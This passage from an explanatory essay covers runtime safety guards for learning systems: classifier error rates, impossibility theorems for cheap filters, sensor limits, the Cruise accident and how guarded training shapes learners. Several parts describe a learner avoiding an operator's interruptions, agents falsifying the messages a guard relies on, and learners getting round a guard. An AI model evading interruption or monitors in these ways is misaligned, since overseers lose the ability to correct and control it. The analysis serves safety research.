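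Error rates can look too low for other reasons. A guard tends to do better on examples it was trained on, a problem that *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) acknowledges in its own measurements of one classifier. The judge of right answers may itself be a learned model. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering. On Fable 5 it finds 78 percent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If both systems miss a harmful conversation, it does not count as a miss in these figures. (This system only flags conversations for later review, and other guards do the blocking.)

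A guard's error rate also applies only to the requests it checks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contract workers had access to models with the filters switched off. The filters would have missed any harmful request in those conversations, whatever their error rate in tests.

### Learning when to open a parachute

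In a Simplex guard, engineers usually write the rule for switching between the learner and the fallback. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that they have to design a new one for each use. Training the switch could save this work and might also produce a better switch.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, tried a learned guard in a simulator of a six-rotor drone. The drone had to follow a route inside an invisible box, and random winds blew it out of the box on about a quarter of unguarded flights. The fallback turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, which ended the flight. The obvious rule, opening the parachute whenever the drone comes within a fixed distance of the edge, treats a drone flying towards the edge the same as one flying away.

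The learned switch used the distances to the edges, the drone's speed in each direction and the wind. In training it received −1 if the drone left the box and −α if it opened the parachute. If p is the chance that the drone will leave the box without help, carrying on costs p on average, and opening the parachute costs α. (This assumes that the parachute always works and ignores a discount on later costs.) The best switch therefore opens the parachute when

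p > α.

With α at 0.1, the guard should open the parachute when the risk of leaving the box is 11 percent, even though 89 out of 100 such flights would have stayed inside. The designers therefore set the balance between misses and false alarms when they decide how bad a lost flight is compared with an escape.

In early attempts the program opened the parachute on every flight. It was trying actions at random, and because an opened parachute couldn't be undone, few of its training flights were completed. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting the training with flights controlled by the fixed-distance rule. The finished switch consistently did better than that rule across a range of settings. These results show that the method can work, but they come from one short route in a simulator, which isn't enough evidence to trust it with a real aircraft.

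More recent systems use neural networks to estimate the safe set. In *ConDR* (2026), a network gives each state a value, and an avoidance manoeuvre takes over when the value falls to zero or below. Researchers tested it on simulated aircraft with a pursuer, starting from states they had verified as safe. Without a filter, between 14 and 21.5 percent of flights ended in a collision. ConDR had the lowest collision rate of the methods they compared, sometimes zero, without intervening more often. But each batch had 400 flights, and if the true collision rate were 0.7 percent, about 6 percent of such batches would still have no collisions.

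*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that the learned safety value of such a guard briefly became negative on a real wheeled robot, which means the robot had left the region where the guard was supposed to keep it. The robot did not hit anything, because the engineers had also left a physical margin around the obstacles, and the guard then brought the value back above zero.

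### A limit on filters that are cheaper than the model

Better training should lower a guard's error rate, and Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust. Size costs money, though, and a guard as large as the chatbot could double the cost of every answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no cheaper filter on requests can work. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

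- the filter runs significantly faster than the model it guards;
- its designers may question the model while they train the filter, but the filter can't see inside the model when in use;
- the filter must accept ordinary harmless requests with high probability, and these requests are varied;
- there are puzzles that are quick to make but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time, which cryptographers widely believe.

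Under these assumptions, for some model and some source of harmful requests, the filter cannot distinguish those requests from harmless ones. A second theorem concerns filters on answers. For every model, there are a standard of harm and a second model with a similar running time such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

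The undecidability result in the previous section left open whether a guard could judge every case that comes up in practice. These theorems are closer to a real filter's situation because they concern practical computing time. But they show only that some models defeat every such filter, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main theorem may be contrived. They reply that weaknesses once thought artificial have later led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from the Ethereum network in 2016. That is a reason to avoid calling a filter proven, but not evidence that a particular chatbot is a model of this kind, and the test results above suggest that today's filters stop most attempts.

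The first theorem does not cover a guard that has access to the model's internals, such as the probe of Cunningham and colleagues. Developers could also still make the filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues ask who would then make sure that the filter is safe.

### Recovering part of the guarantee

Engineers can sometimes prove facts about a small network. Suppose one unit outputs the larger of 0 and 2x − y, where x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1. Its output must then be between 1 and 4. A computer can repeat this calculation layer by layer to get a range that contains every output the network could give for any input in that region. For the car, the computer could check whether a learned guard brakes at every speed and distance where braking is needed.

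The calculated ranges are often too wide to settle the question, so the computer must divide the inputs into smaller regions and try again. Halving each of 36 inputs once gives 69 billion regions. Lazarus and colleagues avoided deep networks for this reason and used a switch that compares two weighted sums, which are much easier to check. The wheeled robot's guard had no such proof, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* describes verification as the step that would turn the guard's good record into a formal statement.

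But someone has to write the statement that the computer must try to prove, such as "The guard brakes whenever the car is too close to the wall." No such statement exists for bad advice, so verification can help a learned guard on a machine but is of little use for a classifier that judges text.

Statistical coverage methods need only labelled examples of harm, not a definition of it. Suppose developers collect 999 harmful requests that the guard has never seen, score them with the guard, and set it to block any request that scores at or above the tenth-lowest score. A new harmful request from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. The guard misses it only if its score is among the ten lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. This limit holds even if the guard was badly trained, although a bad guard would need such a low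 threshold that it blocked nearly everything.

The guarantee assumes that new requests come from the same source as the sample, but people who want to defeat the guard look for requests unlike those in the sample. Once they find one that gets through, they can repeat it. The 1 percent miss rate is also an average, so the guard might miss a rare type of harmful request every time. With n examples, the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1 in n + 1, so guaranteeing one in a billion would take about a billion labelled harmful requests. *Physical AI* (2026) lists evidence of coverage, accurate scores and timely responses among the requirements for a learned permission check.

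Engineers can also put a fixed rule behind the learned parts. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), such a rule overrides a learned controller, whose role "is not to guarantee safety" but to perform well within the limits. A fixed rule could override a learned guard in the same way. In the drug pump, a network might monitor the patient's breathing and block doses that look dangerous, while the fixed rule still blocks any dose that would take the calculated amount above 10 mg. The fixed rule then limits the chance of breaking the harm rule, and the network may prevent some of the harm that can happen even when the harm rule isn't broken, such as harm to patients who clear the drug slowly.

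When a guard must judge text, a fixed rule can control only the procedure. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for AI agents that change a company's cloud computers. Several models judge each change, and the gate ensures that no change skips the required process. The models still have some chance of judging wrongly, and they may all make the same mistake.

The fixed rule also has to be the last check, because if the network in the drug pump could release a dose that the rule had blocked, the 10 mg limit would be only as reliable as the network.

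## Whether the guard sees danger in time and has a safe action left

A guard can act too late even if it has a good harm rule and a fixed, checkable test. The second premise of the argument for guards is that the guard detects danger early enough, and the third is that a safe action is always left. These premises belong together because a warning is useful only while the machine can still avoid the harm.

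### Slippery roads and slow reactions

The car's guard relies on brakes that take 6 m/s off the speed every second. At 20 m/s it can therefore let the learner drive until the wall is 33.3 metres away (ignoring the tenth of a second between checks). If the road is wet and the brakes take off only 3 m/s every second, the car needs 66.7 metres to stop. If it starts braking at 33.3 metres, it reaches the wall at

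√(20² − 2 × 3 × 33.3) = 14.1 m/s, or about 51 km/h.

The guard's code worked perfectly, but one number in its model was wrong.

A delay has a similar effect. If the brakes start to work half a second after the guard should act, a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres before it begins to slow.

| Road and delay | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the wall if the guard should act at 33.3 m |
|---|---|---|
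| Dry, no delay | 33.3 m | 0 |
| Dry, half-second delay | 43.3 m | 11 m/s |
| Wet, no delay | 66.7 m | 14 m/s |
| Wet, half-second delay | 76.7 m | 16 m/s |

A guard can easily be half a second late in seeing danger because it combines several sensor readings before acting. Designers make it do this because sensors sometimes give odd readings, and a guard that reacted to each one would often brake unnecessarily. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, points out that a guard working from a window of L readings finds the state as it was L − 1 readings ago. At ten readings a second, a window of six means a delay of half a second. Tuning the guard to raise fewer false alarms also lets the machine get closer to danger before the guard acts, so the tuning and the delay both reduce the same safety margin.

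### The price of allowing for error

Engineers can allow for these errors by giving the guard a range instead of a single number. Hobbs and colleagues describe models that include how the real machine may differ from the prediction, and safe sets that hold for all of those differences. The car's guard could assume that the brakes slow the car by at least 3 m/s every second and that the delay is at most half a second. At 20 m/s it would start braking 76.7 metres from the wall, and its guarantee would hold on any road where both assumptions are true.

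This caution makes the car drive slower than necessary when the road is dry. Suppose the car is on a winding road where it can see only 40 metres ahead. A guard that assumes a dry road and no delay allows 79 km/h, because the car could still stop within the distance it can see. In any weather, the more cautious guard allows only 51 km/h.

Even the cautious range may be too narrow. On ice the brakes might slow the car by only 1 m/s each second, and it would need 200 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A guard that allowed for ice all year would hold the car to about 30 km/h on the winding road. Someone therefore has to decide which conditions the guarantee will not cover.

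The problem gets worse for guards that simulate the fallback, because small errors build up over the simulation. If a steady wind that the model leaves out accelerates a drone by 0.5 m/s², the predicted position is wrong by 0.25 metres after one second, about 6 metres after five and 25 metres after ten. The guard therefore needs a much wider margin for an escape that takes ten seconds than for one that takes two.

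Better information can make the guard less restrictive. The car could occasionally brake lightly to measure the grip, and the guard could then assume a narrower range of grip. Wan and colleagues prove that, in their scheme, narrowing the range of possible states never removes an action the guard can approve and may add some, so a better sensor can make the machine more useful.

### When safe and dangerous situations look alike

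Sometimes the range includes two situations that call for different decisions. Suppose the car is driving at dusk, and the road ahead is either empty or has a person in dark clothes standing on it. Holding speed is safe on the empty road and unsafe if the person is there. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on any guard that has to decide between such situations. It involves three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

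- the *missed-danger rate*, which is the chance that the guard approves an unsafe action when the person is there;
- the *refusal rate*, which is the chance that the guard refuses to let the car hold its speed when the road is empty;
- the *distinguishability*, which measures how differently the guard's readings behave in the two situations. It is the largest gap between the chance of getting some kind of reading in one situation and the chance of getting it in the other.

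At a distinguishability of 0, every reading is equally likely in both situations, and at 1 the readings always reveal which situation it is. At 0.3, an observer who considered both equally likely beforehand could name the right one at most 65 percent of the time. The theorem is

missed-danger rate + refusal rate + distinguishability ≥ 1.

The proof starts with the case where the person is there. If the guard approves holding speed, it has missed a danger, so the chance of this approval can't exceed the missed-danger rate. Because the guard's decision depends only on its readings (and perhaps on its own random numbers), its chance of approving the same action on the empty road can be higher by at most the distinguishability. That chance is therefore at most the missed-danger rate plus the distinguishability, and the guard must refuse the rest of the time.

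With a distinguishability of 0.3 and a missed-danger rate of 0.01, the refusal rate must be at least

1 − 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.69.

The guard has to refuse the safe action on at least 69 percent of empty roads. If the designers want it to refuse only 20 percent of the time, it will miss at least half of the dangers. A better program or a larger neural network can't improve on this, because the limit comes from the information that reaches the guard.

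More readings can help, but they take time. For independent measurement errors that follow a bell curve, Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on distinguishability that grows with the square root of the number of readings, however well the guard chooses what to measure. If the limit is 0.1 for one reading, it is 0.3 for nine and 0.9 for 81. At ten readings a second, 81 readings take about eight seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels about 160 metres.

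Sometimes a guard cannot tell a dangerous situation from a safe one, however long it looks. If a parked lorry completely hides a child, the camera image is the same as if no child were there. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, notes that a queue of five vehicles had formed in the oncoming lane. If the queue hid the child, looking longer from the same place would not have revealed the child until they came out from behind it.

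### Three ways round the limit

The theorem still allows a machine with imperfect sensors to be safe. Wan and colleagues name three ways to deal with the ambiguity.

1. **Rule out the dangerous situation beforehand.** If a fence keeps people off the road, the guard doesn't have to check for them. The guarantee then relies on the fence, and the chance of a gap in it becomes part of η, the risk left over from the design work.
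2. **Allow only actions that are safe in both situations.** The car can slow down until it could stop for a person whether or not one is there. It never has to find out which situation it is in, but the journey takes longer.
3. **Hand over to the fallback.** If no proposed action is safe in both situations, the guard uses the separately certified behaviour instead.

The list is complete only for designers who insist on safety in every situation the guard can't rule out. Designers can also accept a stated risk and let the machine carry on, as human drivers do when they pass a parked lorry at normal speed.

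Handing control to the fallback works only if the fallback is safe in both situations. When there may be a person ahead of a car, braking is usually safe whether or not the person is there.

### One sensor for both guard and learner

Designers save money and weight if the guard uses the learner's camera. Suppose that camera fails to show a pedestrian in one encounter out of 1,000, and that the learner and the guard otherwise make no mistakes. When the camera fails, the learner outputs a command to drive on, and the guard lets it through because it receives the same faulty image. The car hits one pedestrian in every 1,000 encounters, just as it would without a guard.

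The guard could have its own radar, which also misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the two sensors' failures are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million encounters.

The guard is equally reliable in both designs, so the guarantee that holds for any learner is the same. The gain from separate sensors comes from the learner, which normally brakes for people the guard's radar misses. Designers who rely only on that guarantee could therefore overlook the main disadvantage of sharing a sensor.

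Sharing also causes trouble when somebody can falsify the readings. Al-Eryani studies guards for learning systems that manage mobile phone networks. These guards rely partly on measurements from people's handsets, and an attacker can control some handsets. Engineers can estimate how often ordinary noise will cause errors, but not how often an attacker will send false readings.

If one thermometer reads 20 degrees and another reads 90, a guard can't determine which is false. With three thermometers, it can rely on the two that agree, provided that at most one is false. Al-Eryani proves a general version of this for guards that intervene only when the machine has reached a trigger point. Without measurement noise, such a guard can withstand q falsified channels exactly when the channels left after removing any 2q still provide the information it needs. Otherwise, the attacker can make a safe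 course of events and a dangerous one produce identical readings. The distinguishability is then zero, and every guard that uses those channels must sometimes interrupt the safe course or miss the dangerous one.

A guard can withstand more falsified channels if it has sensors outside the attacker's reach. In Al-Eryani's example network, three counters inside the base station raised the number from two to six. Those figures apply only to that network, but the principle also matters for AI agents. If a guard judges an agent only from the agent's messages and from models of its behaviour, the agent can influence all of the guard's information. Al-Eryani proves that such a guard can't withstand even one falsified channel.

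### Fallbacks that are safe only in some places

Braking to a halt is a good fallback for the car in front of the wall, but a bad one for a car on a level crossing with a train approaching. An aircraft that circles as its fallback is safe only until its fuel runs low, so the fallback has to end with a landing.

Hobbs and colleagues give an example in which one spacecraft has to stay a minimum distance from another. If it has the right position and speed, it can coast around the other craft in an ellipse and stay safe without using fuel. But they warn that a tiny disturbance can push a machine off such a path. In practice, this fallback needs a controller to return the spacecraft to the ellipse, and the corrections use fuel.

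Designers can provide several fallbacks, but then the machine has to choose between them, often just after something has gone wrong. That choice depends on the same sensors and models as the rest of the machine.

### The Cruise accident

Cruise operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The following January, Cruise (2024) filed an investigation report with a California regulator, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The table gives Exponent's times in seconds before and after the Cruise car touched her.

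| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits the woman in the next lane at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 6.5 metres short of the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's computer starts sending braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h |
| +1.8 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then starts to pull over |
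| +5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The woman had walked across the Cruise car's lane against a red signal and paused in front of the Nissan. The Cruise car had correctly identified both her and the Nissan, and its predictions of their paths were consistent with a collision. But its planning software did not account for what might happen if they collided.

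Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. That was when she landed in its lane, so a system that waited for her to land would have had no time to react. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Going by its figures, though, a car that braked as soon as the Nissan struck her could apparently have avoided her. A guard could plan for this only if its model included a car in the next lane throwing a person sideways. But if the guard always allowed for that, the car could hardly drive beside other traffic.

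The fallback then failed. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), one part of the software detected collisions and chose the response. The car could pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on what it had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. This software acted after a collision, but it had to choose a safe behaviour, just as a guard that tries to prevent collisions does.

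The collision detector located the impact using the car's tracking of nearby objects, which relied on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Just before the collision, the lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The detector therefore classified the collision as a side impact, and the car's response to a side impact was to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map marked the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so it moved on, reaching 12 km/h.

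Pulling over makes sense after a scrape along the side, but it can injure a person who is under the car. The two situations looked alike in the tracking data, but a wide-angle camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the collision until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. The limit of Wan and colleagues therefore applied only to a detector that relied on the tracking data, which came from the same system that had lost her before the impact. It did not make this mistake inevitable for the car as a whole.

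The car finally stopped because the software detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others and treated this as a fault. Cruise graded its responses to faults on five levels, according to how well the car could still drive. At the mildest level the car finished the day's work, at the middle level it pulled over, and at the most severe it stopped quickly in its lane. These levels described the car's condition, not what was around or underneath it. The wheel fault happened to trigger the right response, but only about six seconds after the collision.

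Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault contributed to the accident. It also judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. The woman survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

California suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars. Many of the company's leaders lost their jobs, and it then cut its workforce by 24 percent (Koopman, 2024). Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 units that had it, and said the updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October.

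Staying still can also be dangerous. Smart Cities Dive reports that people in San Francisco had complained about stranded Cruise cars almost since the service began, and had said the cars interfered with emergency vehicles. A car that blocks an ambulance can harm a patient its sensors never detect. Cruise's designers therefore had a sensible reason to make the car pull over after many collisions, and a rule that it must always stay put would replace the risk of moving with the risk of blocking the road.

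### Guards that people switch off

A guard that intervenes whenever it is in doubt can itself cause harm. Suppose a driverless car passes 20 places a day where a person might be standing in the dark, and its guard orders a hard stop at 69 percent of the empty ones, as in the earlier calculation. That makes about 14 needless stops a day. If someone is there at one place in 10,000, the car meets a hidden person about once every 500 days. If one hard stop in 2,000 makes the vehicle behind hit the car, the needless stops cause a collision about once every 145 days. With these invented figures, the guard causes more than three collisions for each one it prevents, although most of those it causes would probably be less serious.

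The passengers would complain long before that, and the operator would be tempted to turn the guard off. Hobbs and colleagues make avoiding nuisance interventions a design goal, alongside the more obvious safety properties. The designers of the F-16 system accepted some missed collisions so that pilots would leave it on. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

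A simple calculation shows how much an off switch can matter. A guard that misses 1 percent of dangers while it is on, but is off for a fraction s of the time, misses

s + 0.01 × (1 − s)

of all dangers, if they are equally common whether it is on or off. With the guard off half the time, this comes to 50.5 percent. A less cautious guard that misses 10 percent of dangers does better overall if people always leave it on. It already does better once they switch off the cautious guard for more than about 9 percent of the time.

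Removing the off switch would keep the guard running, but needless stops could still do harm, and a company could still decide not to use the machine. Designers can make a guard both safer and less annoying only by improving the equipment and conditions it relies on, for example with sensors that better distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones, shorter delays, or a fallback that does little damage when the alarm is false.

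## What a learner learns from being overruled

Turning off a guard can be more dangerous if the learner trained with it on, because the learner may never have experienced the results of its own actions.

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when a good score follows it, and a guard that overrides the action changes what follows. If a learner proposes to drive at a wall and the guard brakes instead, the learner gets the score for a car that stopped safely. Whether it keeps proposing to hit the wall depends partly on how its designers record that event.

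Designers can't always avoid the problem by leaving the guard off until training ends. A learner tries many actions at random, and a robot arm that did this in a real factory could hit somebody. It can do no damage in a simulator, but a learner that does well in simulation sometimes does badly on the real machine. Some learners also keep training after they are put into service.

### What the guard changes and what the designers record

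Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort guards for training into three kinds:

- **Masking** removes the unsafe actions before the learner picks, as AlphaZero's program removes illegal moves.
- **Replacement** lets the learner pick and substitutes another action if the pick is unsafe, as a Simplex guard does. The substitute can be a fallback or a random safe action.
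- **Projection** changes an unsafe pick to the closest safe action, as a guard with a barrier function does.

When the guard replaces or projects an action, the designers have to choose whether the training record pairs the score with the action the learner proposed or the one the machine executed. They can also subtract a penalty from the score whenever the guard intervenes. Könighofer and colleagues describe storing each intervention and replaying the unsafe situation to the learner to speed up training.

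### A robot beside a drop

Even a very small grid world shows how much these choices matter. A robot stands on a ledge, one cell to the left of its goal. It can move right to the goal, wait, or move diagonally over a drop. It loses 1 point at every step and 100 points for a fall.

The learner keeps a table that estimates, for each action, the points still to come. All the estimates start at zero. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally picks at random. Without a guard, it ends up with −1 for moving right, −2 for waiting (a wasted step, then a move to the right) and −100 for the drop, so it moves right.

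With a guard, the robot never falls during training, and the number for the drop comes out differently.

| Guard | Action recorded | Number for the drop | Behaviour with the guard on | Behaviour with the guard off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks the drop | Right or wait | 0 | Moves right | Falls |
| Replaces the drop with waiting | Proposed | −2 | Moves right | Moves right |
| Replaces the drop with waiting | Executed | 0 | Proposes the drop, so waits | Falls |
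| Changes the drop to moving right | Proposed | −1 | Proposes either, so moves right | Falls half the time |
| Changes the drop to moving right | Executed | 0 | Proposes the drop, so moves right | Falls |
| Changes the drop to moving right, penalty of 5 | Proposed | −6 | Moves right | Moves right |

(The table ignores the occasional random picks.)

The zeros are the starting values for an action that was never recorded. The learner has no evidence about the drop, but rates it above moving right because zero is higher than the −1 it has learned to expect from moving right. If the table had started at −50, the same three learners would have avoided the drop, but only by luck. A neural network has no blank entries, so it estimates the value of an untried action from the actions it has tried, and its training never checks that estimate.

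In the fourth row the learner has evidence, but it is misleading. Each time the learner proposed the drop, the robot reached the goal one step later, exactly as if the learner had proposed moving right. The penalty breaks this tie, but only if the record contains the proposed action. Otherwise the learner would lose points for the safe action that the guard chose.

### What happened when researchers removed the guard

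Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 learners in simulation for their *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, and tested them with and without a guard. One task was to keep a pendulum within one radian (57 degrees) of upright. The other, which had two- and three-dimensional versions, was to bring a small spacecraft within 20 metres of another at less than 0.2 m/s. The guard enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres.

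They compared five ways of training:

1. no guard;
2. no guard, with a penalty for breaking the rule;
3. a guard, with no penalty;
4. a guard, with a penalty for each intervention;
5. a guard, with the executed action recorded.

They used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and trained ten copies of each combination from different random starting points. PPO learns only from actions its current version chose, while SAC can also learn from actions another controller chose.

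The pendulum was easy, and most learners kept it up with or without the guard. The exceptions were the PPO learners with the executed action recorded, which lasted all 200 steps with the guard on. With it off, the pendulum left the permitted range after 65 steps on average.

The table shows results for PPO on the two-dimensional docking task.

| Training | Docked, guard on | Docked, guard off | Steps over the speed limit per run, guard off |
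|---|---|---|---|
| No guard, speeding penalised | 67–91% | 68–93% | 1.0–1.2 |
| Simplex with a precalculated safe set, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| The same, interventions penalised | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Simplex that simulates the fallback, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| The same, interventions penalised | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Barrier guard with a precalculated safe set, no penalty | 96% | 23% | 127 |
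| The same, interventions penalised | 93% | 80% | 153 |

Most of the learners that trained with a guard were not safe without it. Hamilton and colleagues look for dependence mainly in the score and the success rate, but a learner can succeed without the guard and still depend on it for safety. Without the guard, learners in the second row docked almost as often as with it, but they were speeding for 155 of about 230 steps.

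Penalising interventions solved the problem for one guard but not for the other two, perhaps partly because the penalty was so small. Learners lost 0.001 points per intervention and earned 1 point for docking. Those in the fifth row triggered the guard about 108 times per run, so they lost only about a tenth of a point. But in the three-dimensional version, the same penalty produced learners that docked about as well without this guard as with it. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to later work.

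Recording the executed action badly hurt PPO's performance. It then docked in no more than 3 percent of runs on either version, even with the guard on. SAC rarely docked however it was trained, so these tasks are little help in judging how well it would do without a guard.

Small differences in the table may be chance. The learners in the top row trained without a guard, so the guard the researchers later tested them with should not affect their success rate with the guard off. That rate still varied from 68 to 93 percent across four batches. The jump from one speeding step to 150 is much too big to explain by chance.

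Hamilton and colleagues conclude that learners sometimes come to depend on the guard, partly because of the random starting point, and that training with a guard always carries this risk. For a learner that must work alone, they found it best to train without a guard and penalise violations, provided the learner can commit them somewhere harmless. Where it can't, they recommend training with a guard and penalising the learner when the guard intervenes.

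### Training a learner that will keep its guard

If the guard will always be there, designers can ask which kind lets the learner perform best. Krasowski and colleagues tested masking, replacement and projection with five learning algorithms on a pendulum and a simulated drone. Every guarded learner obeyed the rule throughout training, while the unguarded ones sometimes broke it even after they had stopped improving.

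Replacement gave the highest scores on average and needed far fewer interventions than projection. With projection, small rounding errors sometimes left the guard unable to find any permitted action. Penalising interventions improved the scores further, and penalised learners beat the average of the unguarded ones. Recording the executed action helped with projection but made results worse with replacement, because a replacement is often an action the learner would hardly ever have chosen, and algorithms like PPO assume that the learner chose the recorded actions.

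Both studies favour penalties and find that PPO learns badly from substituted actions. Krasowski and colleagues compare scores only with the guard in place, while Hamilton and colleagues also compare them with the guard removed. However, both studies use small, simple machines, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty could fail elsewhere if the learner finds an unintended way to avoid it.

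More recent work gives a theoretical reason to train with the guard on. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, consider a perfect guard, which intervenes only when an action could take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. They treat the guard as part of the learner's surroundings and prove three things about a machine that starts in the safe set:

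- It stays there throughout training, whatever the learner proposes.
- A learning algorithm that would settle on a good solution without the guard still does so with it, provided that the surroundings do not change over time and the scores are bounded.
- The best learner under this guard, used with the same guard, scores as well as the best safe controller.

The last result holds because the guard leaves every safe action unchanged, so the best safe behaviour remains available, and the machine never executes an unsafe action. In tests on a standard set of simulated tasks, Oh and colleagues found no violations during training, and the final scores matched or exceeded those of unguarded learners.

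Perfect guards are rare, though, and under a stricter one the learner can lose whatever performance the extra caution costs.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the learner's own proposals are safe. Under its assumptions, an unsafe proposal earns the same score as the action the guard substitutes, so the learner gains nothing by proposing the safe action itself, as in the fourth row of the robot's table. A learner can be optimal in the theorem's sense and still step over the drop half the time once somebody removes the guard.

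*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) openly accepts this dependence. It trains robots for contests against an opponent and calls it critical to use the same guard in training and in service. The learner then discovers which tactics avoid needless interventions, that is, how to "cooperate with the filter".

### Training a learner to do without its guard

Other researchers use the guard only during training. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation with a barrier guard and an extra score for respecting the barrier. They then removed the guard, because a humanoid has little computing time to spare and its sensors are noisy. The real robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it.

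This is good evidence that a learner can pick up a rule from a guard, but it is not a guarantee for the robot on the stairs. The proof by Yang and colleagues shows that a barrier condition written for continuous time still roughly holds in a simulator that moves in small steps. It covers only a controller that satisfies the condition, and nobody has proved that the trained network always does.

A falling number of interventions is weaker evidence. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), a learner steers a drifting car. Early in training, the guard heavily changes the learner's steering. Later it makes fewer corrections as the learner's commands become smoother and safer. The learner has probably absorbed part of the rule, but only a test with the guard off would show how it behaves in the situations that still need correction.

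### Interruptions that a learner should ignore

Responding to being overruled is sometimes harmful, though it has seemed desirable so far. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 points on average (ignoring the time it takes to go out). The interruptions thus teach the robot to stay inside, even though its designers still consider carrying boxes more important.

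Orseau and Armstrong work through an even smaller case. In room 1 the learner can stay and earn 0.9 points per step, or earn 1 point and move to room 2. There it can earn 1 point again, but an operator may interrupt and force it to take an action that earns nothing. The value of a point halves with each step of delay.

- Staying in room 1 forever is worth 0.9 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 1.8.
- Going to room 2 without interruptions is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.
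- If the operator interrupts half the time, going to room 2 is worth at most 1 + ½ × ½ + (¼ + ⅛ + …) = 1.75.

A learner that takes the interruptions into account learns to stay in room 1, where nobody can interrupt it. It therefore avoids the operator, even though it has no model of one.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if, however often people have interrupted it, its behaviour approaches what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep tables like the one for the robot on the ledge. After each step, they move the number for the executed action towards a target:

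- Q-learning's target is the points just earned + γ × the *highest* number in the next state.
- Sarsa's target is the points just earned + γ × the number for the action *actually taken* in the next state.

Here γ is the discount for delay, which is one half in the example. If the operator interrupts in room 2, the learner takes the worthless action there. Sarsa includes that action's low value in the value of entering the room, while Q-learning uses the best action available there, so the interruption does not affect that value. To remove this bias, Sarsa only needs to compute its target with an action drawn from the learner's own preferences instead of the one the operator imposed.

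The proof requires a finite number of states, each reachable from any other, and a learner that keeps trying every action in every state. The chance that pressing the button has an effect must therefore start below 1 and rise towards 1 as training goes on.

These conditions suit a stop button for mistakes that people can put right, but not a guard against crashes. A wrecked car cannot return to its earlier states, and a guard that sometimes lets a car hit the wall so that the learner can try it would defeat its purpose. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised learner in a much larger class of environments, though no computer could run that learner. They leave open whether all algorithms can be made safely interruptible, and name policy-search algorithms, which include PPO, as a doubtful case.

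Safe interruptibility is also in tension with the penalty that worked well in the experiments. A penalty makes the learner avoid situations in which the guard steps in. This is useful when the guard has prevented a crash, since crashing is bad in itself, but in the warehouse it would only give the robot another reason to stay indoors. A learner can also avoid the penalty by getting around the guard instead of acting safely, so designers who use a penalty have more reason to check that the guard can't be bypassed.

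### Learning the rule, leaning on the guard or working at its edge

Training with a guard can produce three quite different learners, and they affect the guarantee differently.

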